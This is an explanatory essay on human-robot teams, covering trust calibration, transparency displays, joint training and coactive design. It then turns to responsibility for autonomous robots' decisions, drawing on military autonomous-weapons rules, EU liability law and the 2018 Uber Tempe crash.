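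The stakes also differed. The Lego robot could give someone a boring job but couldn't send anyone into danger, and everybody could see within minutes whether its plan had worked. Unlike the Lego participants, cadets are training to become leaders, so a machine that leads would take over part of their future profession.

Experience could change either result. The cadets were judging teams they had only read about, and Gombolay and colleagues had wrongly predicted what their own participants would like. Ninety minutes with a helpful robot is also a poor guide to how people would feel after taking instructions from one for years. An army could learn more by letting software assign sentry shifts and vehicle loads in a platoon for several months. The lieutenant could change any assignment, and researchers could record how often she did and whether the soldiers still knew where everyone was when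 the software failed.

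## What makes a mixed team succeed?

A lieutenant with the right authority over her robots can still fail if they keep breaking down or if she relies on them at the wrong moments. The evidence on preventing these failures is strongest for making the robots reliable and fairly good for displays that explain their plans. It is weaker for joint training, and weakest for methods of designing how people and robots depend on each other.

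Many of the studies measure trust rather than results, partly because a questionnaire is much cheaper than a mission. A team needs its trust to be calibrated rather than as high as possible, so that people rely on a robot as much as its reliability warrants. Suppose a search robot recognises 95% of casualties in clear air and 60% in smoke. An operator who has only used it in clear air may rely on it just as much in smoke and leave people behind, while one who has only seen it in smoke may waste time in clear air by having firefighters search every room again.

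### Reliability and trust

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined 20 studies of automated aids that sometimes raised false alarms or missed things. They estimated that when an aid is right less than about 70% of the time, people do worse with it than without it, because they keep using it and act on its mistakes. The threshold for a robot depends on what the team could do without it, so a robot that finds only 60% of casualties is still worth sending into a wing that no firefighter can enter.

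Reliability also seems to affect trust more than most other things researchers have measured. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) combined 10 studies that reported correlations and 11 experiments that compared groups. Trust had a correlation of 0.34 with the robot's performance, such as how often it failed, 0.09 with characteristics of the people, and 0.03 with the robot's attributes, such as its personality or how human it looked.

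In the experiments, better robot performance raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations. About three quarters of the people with the better robot would trust it more than the average person with the worse one. Only two experiments tested this, but their results were very similar. The robot's attributes mattered more in the experiments than in the correlations, with an effect of 0.47.

A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for only about 12% of the differences in trust. Only two experiments tested human factors, and they disagreed, so there is little reason to conclude that the people don't matter. A later update by Hancock's group still found that the robot matters more than the person, but some human factors now counted too, such as satisfaction with the interaction, according to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*. Satisfaction is a strange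 thing to count as a human factor, since a reliable robot may well cause it.

In *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) reasoned that trust involves having something to lose, so they sorted 21 studies by what put people at risk: depending on a robot of unknown competence, giving it personal information, playing a game for money, or being near a large, heavy machine. When people depended on a robot of unknown competence, researchers' changes to the robot or the situation raised trust by 0.49 standard deviations. The effects in the other three groups were smaller and could have been due to chance. But the four groups didn't differ significantly, so this is only weak support for putting performance first.

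People may not use a robot that behaves unexpectedly. Hancock and colleagues describe an armed ground robot that the US military sent to Iraq in 2007. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe. A bomb disposal unit, by contrast, named its robot Sgt. Talon and gave it promotions and Purple Hearts for its good work.

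Designers can also change trust without changing reliability. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a meta-analysis of 65 articles, found that trust depends partly on things that don't affect performance, and it lists humanlike features among the predictors. The researchers expect designers to use such findings to raise or lower trust as required. Giving an unreliable robot a friendly face may therefore make the team perform worse, because people may trust the robot too much.

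People also judge a robot by whether it agrees with what they can see. *Trust in the Danger Zone* describes an experiment in which participants rated their trust in a robot's threat assessments at about 4 out of 5 when the assessment matched the visible danger, and about 2.5 when it didn't. The lower trust is sensible, because a mismatch often means the robot is wrong. But a robot is most useful when its sensors detect something people can't see, such as gas in a corridor that looks safe, and that is also when people will trust it least.

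### Following a robot that had just failed

The best-known experiment on excessive trust in robots is reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot guided each of 26 volunteers through a building, and the researchers then staged a fire, filling a corridor with smoke. All 26 followed the robot in the emergency, including the half who had just seen it guide them badly.

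The robot in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. When it performed badly, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it reached the conference room. There the volunteers completed a survey and read an article behind a closed door, while the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them to an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left the building the way they came in, through a door with exit signs.

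The researchers tested more extreme failures with other volunteers, which brought the total to 42. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. The robot pointed six people towards a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Two squeezed past the furniture into the room, two stood with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the exit, according to Gizmodo. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

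Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't clearly a mistake. The back exit was real, and a volunteer could reasonably have thought the fire was near the entrance. The volunteers, mostly students, may also have assumed a university wouldn't put them in danger. The dark room is harder to explain this way, but six people are too few for a reliable percentage.

Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot had become an authority figure for people under time pressure. In their earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did stop trusting a robot that had made mistakes. In other evacuation experiments, people tended to follow a crowd rather than a robot, so a robot's authority may be weaker when other people are around.

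An operator knows her robot much better than these volunteers did and may have practiced with it for hours. Still, the experiment suggests that a team shouldn't count on people in a hurry to remember earlier failures. The volunteers questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. A robot that is unsure of its route should therefore show this at the time, not just in an earlier report.

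Munjal Desai and colleagues (2013) tested something similar with a robot that displayed its confidence while people chose between driving it and letting it drive itself. The display affected when people took over, but not how much they said they trusted the robot. People's trust ratings during the run also fell after early failures, a drop that a questionnaire at the end missed. Researchers who want to know whether trust is calibrated therefore need to record when people rely on the robot and whether the robot was right at those moments.

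### Showing what the robot is doing, why, and what it expects

Giving people this kind of information is usually called transparency. In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which divides the information into three levels: what the robot is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. These levels follow the three parts of situation awareness.

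After the search robot finds rubble and changes its route, its display at level 1 shows the new order of rooms: workshop, store, office. At level 2, it shows why: the rubble has raised the time for the office from 3 minutes to 12, and the software estimates a 30% chance of finding the missing person there. At level 3, it shows the predicted total search time, 27 minutes, and how uncertain that prediction is.

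Level 2 often lets the operator catch a mistake. If a colleague has just told her that the missing person phoned from the office, she can see that the 30% is far too low and send the robot there first. If she saw only the order of rooms, she would have no reason to suspect that the software lacked this information.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the three levels with people who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered another as a backup. Each person did eight missions with level 1, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because the software lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent.

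People accepted good plans and rejected bad ones more often as the display showed more information, and their trust also rose. They didn't take longer to respond, and their workload didn't increase. In earlier experiments, transparency had also improved performance and trust calibration, but it had slowed responses and increased workload.

This body of research is still fairly small. A review by the DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, found five studies that varied transparency in this way. Several of them came from Chen's own laboratory, and they used simulations with well-prepared explanations. Outside a simulation, a robot in a damaged building might give a clear explanation based on an inaccurate map.

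More information can also make people less careful. In 2016, Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a convoy of three vehicles while software suggested route changes, which were right only 66% of the time. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the software gave its reasons than when it gave none. When it gave more detail, the number of wrong suggestions they accepted rose again. The extra detail may have been hard to interpret, or it may have made the software look more competent than it was.

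Trust is therefore a risky measure of a good explanation. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate correlation between how well people could understand an AI system and how much they trusted it. More trust is good if the system deserves it, but a convincing explanation of a bad plan also raises trust. Developers should include some wrong plans when they test explanations, as Mercado and colleagues did, and count how many of the wrong plans people reject.

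### Communicating and training together

A display can explain one decision, but a team under pressure can't explain everything, so its members need roughly the same understanding of the task and of who does what. Psychologists call this a shared mental model. When Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 65 studies of human teams, they found a correlation of nearly 0.4 between team performance and shared understanding or related kinds of team knowledge. This is slightly stronger than Hancock's correlation between a robot's performance and trust, and team performance matters more than trust, but the teams in these studies had no robots.

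The main benefit of knowing what teammates need is that people pass on information before anyone asks for it. If a firefighter knows that the ground robot needs the north staircase and sees that it has collapsed, she reports this before the robot drives there.

Nathan McNeese and colleagues (2018) compared 30 three-person crews that photographed targets from a simulated unmanned aircraft. In some crews, all three members were ordinary participants. In others, software acted as the pilot and exchanged text messages with a human navigator and photographer. In the rest, the pilot was an experimenter who had practised giving and requesting information at the right time. These crews did best. Crews with the software pilot scored about as well overall as the ordinary crews but handled each target less efficiently.

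In the same line of experiments, crews with the software pilot also volunteered less information. The software needed messages in a form it could process, and it didn't anticipate what its teammates needed to know. A current language model would understand the messages much better. It would still need to keep track of what the photographer already knew, because if it sent her everything, she would have to pick out what she needed.

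Training can change what both sides expect. Stefanos Nikolaidis and Julie Shah (2013) borrowed cross-training from human teams, whose members swap jobs to learn what the others need. In their experiment, a person placed screws and a robot arm drilled them in. During training, the two sometimes switched roles, so the robot could learn the person's preferred order by watching them do its job. People in the comparison group rated each of the robot's actions as good or bad. When the pairs later worked together, the teams that had swapped roles spent 71% more time moving simultaneously, and the person spent 41% less time idle.

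This is unusually direct evidence that joint training can help a person and a real robot work together. But the task was done on a table, where the order of the screws is easy to learn and a mistake does little harm. It is unclear how an operator and a flying drone would swap roles, although the operator could plan a few searches in simulation while the software records which rooms she picks.

Armies have more experience training people than robots. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army, predicts that the Army will learn from civilian uses of AI, but only after considerable adaptation. It also notes that members of the best small units can recognise each other in the dark by silhouette and gait, and that the best staffs learn their commander's style over time. A software update could make this kind of familiarity harder to build with a robot. If the update changes how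 the robot approaches a door, soldiers may have to unlearn habits that took them months to acquire.

The Army Research Laboratory's simulation with 13 soldiers is one of the few recent tests with military crews. Military Times reports that over two weeks, the soldiers developed effective ways of coordinating with the vehicles, which fits the idea that practicing together helps. But the article mentions no comparison with crews that had trained differently, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator. The study also covered only one formation. In another study, on reconnaissance, the laboratory concluded that trust, communication and shared understanding between soldiers and robots all need more research.

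Part of the difficulty is that commanders have no accepted test yet of whether a platoon is ready to work with its robots. According to the U.S. Army, researchers and West Point cadets simulated a gunnery crew with crewed and uncrewed vehicles to find out which measures could indicate trust and cohesion. They collected questionnaires, scores, messages, and behavioural and physiological data.

Rowland and Hester, the retired soldiers who want robots in brigades, propose introducing them before such questions are settled. Brigades would get enough robots to train with at their home bases, so that soldiers find failures before going to the Army's large combat training centres. This makes sense as long as the units record the failures and keep the same robots long enough to learn from them.

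### Designing for interdependence

Training helps people work with the robots they have, but developers can also build robots that people are able to help. The best-known method for this is *Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues. They start from the idea that a robot that does more by itself may still need as much from others, though it may need different things, such as a warning that someone has blocked its route.

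They set three requirements for every member of the team, human or robot. Each must be observable, so that others can tell what it is doing and what state it is in. Each must be predictable enough for others to plan around it. Each must also be directable, so that others can influence what it does with an order, a suggestion or a warning.

To apply this to a particular job, the developers split it into parts. For each part, they ask whether a team member can do it alone, can do it but not reliably, needs help, or can't do it at all. They then ask whether another member's help is essential or would only make the work faster or more reliable. The table below shows this analysis for a search with a ground robot and a drone.

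| Part of the search | Ground robot | Drone | Operator | What the team needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding an open door | Can do it, but slowly | Can speed it up from above | Can catch mistakes | One map that both robots can use |
| Climbing the stairs | Can do it, but sometimes slips | Can't help | Can make it more reliable by steering | An early warning of slipping, and a quick way to take over |
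| Deciding whether a warm shape is a person | Needs help | Can't help | Essential | The image itself as well as the software's label |
| Reporting from the basement | Needs help, as it has no radio contact there | Essential, as a radio relay at a window | Can't help | Notice before the drone leaves to recharge |

A list of each robot's abilities would miss the problem in the last row. The ground robot can search the basement and the drone can relay messages, but if the drone leaves without notice, a casualty report may not get through. The drone's battery level must be observable to the ground robot's software, and the drone's departure must be predictable. The operator must also be able to delay the departure or order the ground robot upstairs first.

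The table also shows where the team has alternatives. If the drone crashes, the ground robot can still find a door, but more slowly. It can also drive up from the basement to report, so the team needs the relay only for prompt reports. A team with several ways to do a job can cope with more failures, but its operator has more to learn.

The main evidence for coactive design comes from competitions. Johnson's team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, used it in the 2013 DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which teams had a simulated humanoid robot drive a vehicle, walk over rough ground and attach a hose. The team came first of 26, and in 2015 it came second in the final with real robots. But it also had very good programmers and walking software, and nobody ran the same robot with a different design method, so it is unclear how much coactive design contributed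 to these results.

A smaller experiment by the same group supports the reasoning behind the method. People and software agents worked together to deliver coloured blocks in a simulated game. Making the agents more autonomous reduced people's workload but made it harder for them to know what the agents were doing. The most autonomous agents didn't produce the best teams, contrary to what developers would expect if they considered only how much a robot can do by itself.

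### Does the team do better than its best member?

A team with a reliable, open and well-integrated robot may still do no better than it would without the robot or without the person. Hancock and colleagues warned in 2011 that adding robots to human teams doesn't always improve the results.

The largest body of evidence concerns AI software rather than robots. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two was better alone. It still scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, so Martech Zone is wrong to conclude from the study that the combination is worse than either alone. The combination usually fell short because the software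 alone did better still.

In one of the experiments, people trying to detect fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the software 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, people identifying birds in photographs were right 81% of the time alone, the software 73%, and the two together 90%. Where people were more accurate than the software, they also seemed better at judging when to ignore its answers.

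When a robot's software chooses between two possible answers, an operator who overrules it improves the team's accuracy only if she is right more than half the time. Suppose a search robot's software labels 100 warm shapes as "person" or "not a person" and gets 90 right. The operator overrules it on ten of them. If she is right about three, the team gets 86 right, fewer than the software alone. If she is right about seven, the team gets 94 right.

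The 106 experiments show the same pattern. On average, people and software together did better than either alone when people were better than the software, and worse than the software alone when the software was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. MIT Sloan (2024) emphasises the more promising results from tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, but only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Showing people explanations or the software's confidence made no significant difference, which is another reason to be cautious about the good results with transparency.

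Later studies don't settle the question. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone about 90%. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, but the researchers didn't test AI alone. Software has improved a great deal since 2023, so it probably now outperforms people at more tasks, and at such tasks combinations tended to do worse than the software alone.

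These results apply only partly to robots. In most of these experiments, the person and the software could each do the whole task. But a firefighter can't enter a wing full of gas, and the ground robot can't be sure that a warm shape is a person, so neither could finish the search alone. The team can then beat its best member because each does something the other can't. Splitting the job this way also avoids having to choose whether to believe the person or the robot.

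The result applies much better to parts of the job that both the operator and the software can do, such as recognising a casualty or a tank in an image. If the software becomes more accurate than the operator at this, her corrections may make the identifications less accurate. An army may still want her to approve every shot, but it shouldn't assume that her approval improves accuracy. It could check by recording the software's answer, her answer and the truth in a few hundred exercises.

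Hardly any studies have fully compared mixed teams with both people alone and robots alone. A full comparison would have people without robots, robots without an operator, and mixed teams search similar buildings under the same time limit. It would also count the people who maintain and recover the robots as team members. Finding one more casualty than a crew of four firefighters is a weaker result if the mixed team takes ten people to run.

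### Teammate or tool?

Researchers also disagree about whether a robot can be a member of a team. Hancock and colleagues thought that military robots, which soldiers mostly saw as tools, might become "full-fledged team members" as their abilities grew. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had argued against this aim in 2007. Human teammates share goals, understand each other's thinking and put the group's interests before their own. Groom and Nass thought robots did these things poorly, and preferred to design them to complement people rather than replace a human teammate.

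Gary Klein and colleagues (2004) wanted automation to behave like a "team player", which includes being predictable, accepting direction and giving warning when it can't do what others expect of it. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects this comparison in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He argues that thinking of machines as teammates leads designers to imitate people instead of building powerful tools that people control. He prefers clear displays, good logs and reliable ways to intervene.

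In practice the two sides want many of the same things. A robot that shows its battery level and next destination is both a better tool and a better teammate. The two sides disagree mainly about how much the robot should adapt to people. A good human colleague notices that the operator always checks the stairs first and starts doing the same without being asked, while a good tool behaves the same way every time. If the search robot learns one operator's habits, the team may work more smoothly, as in the cross-training experiment, but the operator on the next shift will find the robot less predictable.

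The teammate and tool views also differ over initiative. When a drone detects that a ground robot has lost contact, on the teammate view it should offer to act as a relay, while on the tool view it should display the lost connection and let the operator decide. An operator can easily make such decisions for two robots but can't handle every case with forty, so robots will need some of the behaviour of teammates, whatever people call them.

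The word "teammate" affects how people treat a robot. The bomb disposal unit's Purple Hearts were probably partly a joke, but soldiers who are attached to a robot may hesitate to send it into danger, even though that is its purpose. Calling it a teammate might also lead people to expect judgement or loyalty that its software lacks. But people who see a robot purely as a tool may not think to warn it about a blocked staircase.

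James Walliser and colleagues (2019) found that when they presented an autonomous agent as a teammate instead of a tool, people felt and behaved more like members of a team, but the team didn't perform better. Performance improved in a second experiment, when the team did an exercise in setting goals and agreeing on roles before starting work. An operator and two firefighters could do the same in a few minutes before a search by agreeing which robot goes where, who confirms a casualty, and what everyone does if the drone has to leave.

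## Who is responsible for what the robot decides?

Even when a team agrees on everyone's role before a search, a decision that none of its members made can still cause harm. Suppose a ground robot is searching the second floor of the damaged building, with orders to stay out of the east wing, keep a fifth of its battery and report any casualty at once. It finds a casualty but has no radio contact, so its software picks the landing of the north staircase as a place with a better signal. The robot drives there, stops and starts sending images. A firefighter who is running out of air comes down the same stairs, loses half a minute climbing over the robot, and is hospitalized for smoke inhalation.

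The robot stayed within all its limits. Its designer wrote a general routine for finding a signal and never thought of this landing. The operator wanted prompt reports but didn't choose where the robot would stop. The commander ordered a search of the floor and said nothing about the stairs.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn. Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur paper, applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. In this argument, people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and influence. If a machine works out its own actions, nobody may be able to foresee or influence a particular one. The machine can't deserve blame either, because punishing it would be meaningless, so nobody is to blame. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong,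 because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads to a system's deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility. On the staircase, the chain includes the company that released the signal routine, the official who approved the robot for rescue work, the commander who let robots and firefighters share the stairs, and the operator who had the robot on her map.

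This gives an inquiry a list of people to question, but taking part in a chain of decisions isn't a fault in itself. The inquiry still has to ask whether each person could have foreseen this kind of harm and prevented it with reasonable effort, and whether doing so was their job.

The responsibility gap argument goes wrong if it requires people to have foreseen the exact event in order to be responsible for it. Someone who lets a dog run loose beside a road is to blame for a crash it causes, even if they couldn't have said when it would happen. People can easily foresee that a robot may stop in a narrow passage that others need, and a rule against stopping on stairs is easy to write. The company is therefore at fault, and perhaps the commander as well. The operator is much less at fault if she was helping another robot and her screen showed only "transmitting".

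A harder version of the case supports the other side. Suppose the company did write a rule that the robot must leave 80 centimetres free, and tested it in 500 searches, some of them in smoke. On this landing, an unusual mix of smoke and wet tiles makes the laser scanner overestimate the width. Everyone took reasonable care, so nobody in the chain deserves blame, even though the chain is complete.

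Although one could call this an accident, it differs from a falling ceiling because the robot was doing a job that a firefighter used to do. If a firefighter had blocked the landing, the inquiry could have asked him why, and might have blamed him, but replacing him with a robot removed the person who could answer.

The organisation can owe the firefighter an explanation and compensation even if no individual deserves blame, because it accepts the risk across all its searches. Suppose each search carries a 1 in 10,000 chance that a robot seriously injures someone in a way nobody predicted. A single operator can reasonably treat this as remote, but a rescue service that runs 10,000 searches has a 63% chance of at least one such injury. The service can predict that an injury will probably happen, though not how, and it accepts this in return for the people its robots find.

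### What makes human control meaningful?

Campaigners want to prevent the gap by keeping people in meaningful control. Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the UN talks in March, that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. The term has no agreed definition, but Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier work by Merel Ekelhof and Amanda Eklund. The right-hand column below applies them to an operator with twenty planning robots.

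| Element | What it demands | With twenty planning robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training and information | The operator can make informed decisions because she knows the system and it gives her clear, reliable information | She knows how the robots choose where to stop, and her screen shows which ones have stopped and why |
| Ability to intervene in time | She can change the robot's task, switch it off or prevent an action, and has time to understand the situation first | Robots warn her early enough even when several need her at once |
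| Tested reliability | Good design and extensive testing make the system predictable | The tests include all twenty robots, with people moving among them |
| Accountability framework | It covers the system from the first design to its retirement | Every robot has a named person behind its software, its approval and its current task |

Intervening in time is the hardest of these to achieve with many robots. Suppose the operator needs 10 seconds to notice a set of alerts and then 20 seconds to understand and deal with each one. A single robot must warn her 30 seconds ahead, but if three robots raise alerts together, the one she deals with last must warn her 70 seconds ahead. A button that halts the whole team would be quicker, but it wouldn't have helped the firefighter, because the robot on the landing had already stopped and the operator needed a quick way to move it.

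In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for such control that don't depend on anyone watching a screen.

One condition, which they call "tracking", is that the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The robot on the landing tracked the need to help casualties quickly but not the need to let people get out. The person in charge of many robots has to check this for the team as well as for each machine, because three robots might each leave room for a firefighter to pass and still block the landing together.

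The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. On the staircase, tracing fails because the programmer didn't know how firefighters use stairs and the commander didn't know the signal routine. The organisation could fix this by having an engineer and an experienced fire officer examine the routine together and giving one of them the authority to reject it.

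By this account, a stop button does not guarantee meaningful control, and people can have such control over a machine that acts without their approval. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, gives the pilot no time to approve the manoeuvre, but it serves a purpose the pilot shares, and engineers and pilots understand what it does.

The two conditions are weak because they come with no way to measure them. Reasons also conflict, as they did on the landing, and tracking doesn't settle how long a casualty report can acceptably be delayed to keep a staircase clear. Somebody has to decide that and put it in the robot's limits. Hepworth and colleagues, who prefer meaningful human command, would rely on controls shared across a military unit instead of one person's ability to intervene. This is more realistic with many robots, but a unit can share accountability so widely that nobody in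 it has to answer for the robots' decisions.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's rules are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hepworth and colleagues describe this definition as the one people cite most often. The four vehicles at Fort Knox fall outside it as long as they wait for a person to decide to fire.

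The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve each shot, and the directive doesn't use the term "meaningful human control". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Exemptions include some supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent. People who authorise or operate these weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

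The review makes it easier to find out who approved a weapon, but it is much less help in determining who is responsible when an approved weapon does something unexpected. The word "appropriate" is also vague enough to allow a commander to supervise one robot closely or fifty loosely.

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On the night of 4 to 5 September 2026, the treaty's group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible agreement. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding. According to the group chair's speech, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the text requires control and human judgement to ensure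 that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law. It also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

States disagree about how much control this means. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that the words don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control. The United States had sought flexibility on human judgement, Reuters reports.

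The text also became weaker in ways that matter for finding out who is responsible. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version left out references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, among other things. An earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), stated that responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". That statement is of limited use to an inquiry if nobody can reconstruct what the machine did and who instructed it.

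The definition in the September text creates another difficulty because it covers weapons and other technology that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari considers a network in which one machine detects a target, another confirms it and a third attacks. The machines' roles may change from minute to minute, so people can't always know beforehand which combination will count as the weapon or fully list who will be in charge of it. A team that only operates scouting drones might find out afterwards that one of them was part of an autonomous weapon.

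The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states had pushed for a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three could block a treaty.

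For now, armies have to rely on the existing law of war, which places duties on states and people. The expert group's chair told Reuters that some governments see accountability gaps in it, ThePrint reported in March. Such gaps can arise because war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a commander whose robot unexpectedly attacks a bus may not have committed one. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent his subordinates' crimes, but a robot can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't clearly apply. The state is still responsible for what its armed forces do, including with robots. That can lead to compensation and an apology, but it may not lead to any individual being held responsible.

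### Who pays when a civilian robot causes harm?

Civil law can compensate people without finding anyone guilty. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they weren't careless. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update under its control. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

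The injured firefighter would have to show that the robot was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. He wouldn't have to prove that a programmer was careless. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. This helps a great deal with a planning robot, because usually only the company has the records.

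In the harder version, with the wet tiles, he might still lose. A court could find that the robot was as safe as people are entitled to expect. In many member states, the company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The responsibility gap therefore becomes a question of who pays for unforeseeable harm. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

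Safety rules apply before anyone has been hurt. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements for machines that change their own behaviour or work with varying degrees of autonomy. Their control systems must not make them act outside their defined task and movement space. The control systems must also record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. If an autonomous mobile machine needs a supervisor, the supervisor must be able to stop and restart it remotely or move it to a safe position.

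A remote command to move to safety would have helped on the landing, if the robot had received it. The limit on task and space would not have helped, because the robot was doing its job inside its permitted area, and the regulation can't specify for every building which permitted places become dangerous when people need to leave.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the operator as the nearest person, even if they had little real control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

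People often discuss the idea in connection with a death in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. A television show was streaming on her phone, and she looked up about a second before the impact.

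The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It wasn't designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it finally recognised the danger, it delayed hard braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of false alarms. It warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

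The board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly, and doing too little to guard against the complacency that automation causes. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

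The case fits Elish's idea only partly. Vasquez had a working brake and steering wheel, and the board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react, so she deserves some blame. But Uber had assigned one person to a long, uneventful watch, which people do badly, and had designed the software to depend on her in an emergency. She was the only person convicted of a crime, although other people's decisions also contributed to the death.

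An operator of many planning robots is more exposed to blame than Vasquez was. Vasquez had one car and could see the road, while an operator with twenty robots may learn of a danger only from an alert. If she has only seconds to approve each plan, she is on record as having approved every one but has little control over any of them. An organisation might keep an approval step mainly to have someone to blame.

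Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorised self-driving car generally can't be prosecuted for how it drives while the system is on. A company is responsible instead. The person must still take over when the car warns them to, provided the warning gives them enough time. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The immunity covers only authorised cars, so it wouldn't protect a safety driver in a test car like Uber's.

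### What an organisation has to record and assign

An inquiry can trace a robot's decision to people only if the organisation has kept a record of who set the robot's limits, who approved the system for this kind of work, and who could have stopped it at the time.

| What to assign | What to record | On the staircase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the limits | The order as the robot received it, later changes, and who made them | Whether anyone considered a ban on stopping on stairs, and who left it out |
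| Who approved the system | The software version, the tests, the known weaknesses, and who accepted the remaining risk | Whether the signal routine was in the version that the fire service tested |
| Who could stop it | Who was in charge of the robot minute by minute, what their screen showed, and whether the link worked | Whether the operator could see that the robot was on the landing, and could move it |

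Each person named as responsible needs the authority to match. The official who approves the robot must be able to refuse it or restrict it to empty buildings, and needs time to read the test results. If she has approved fifty systems and never delayed one or added a condition, her approval may be a formality. The operator needs the right to give back some of her robots when she can't follow them all, without having to justify the decision during the mission.

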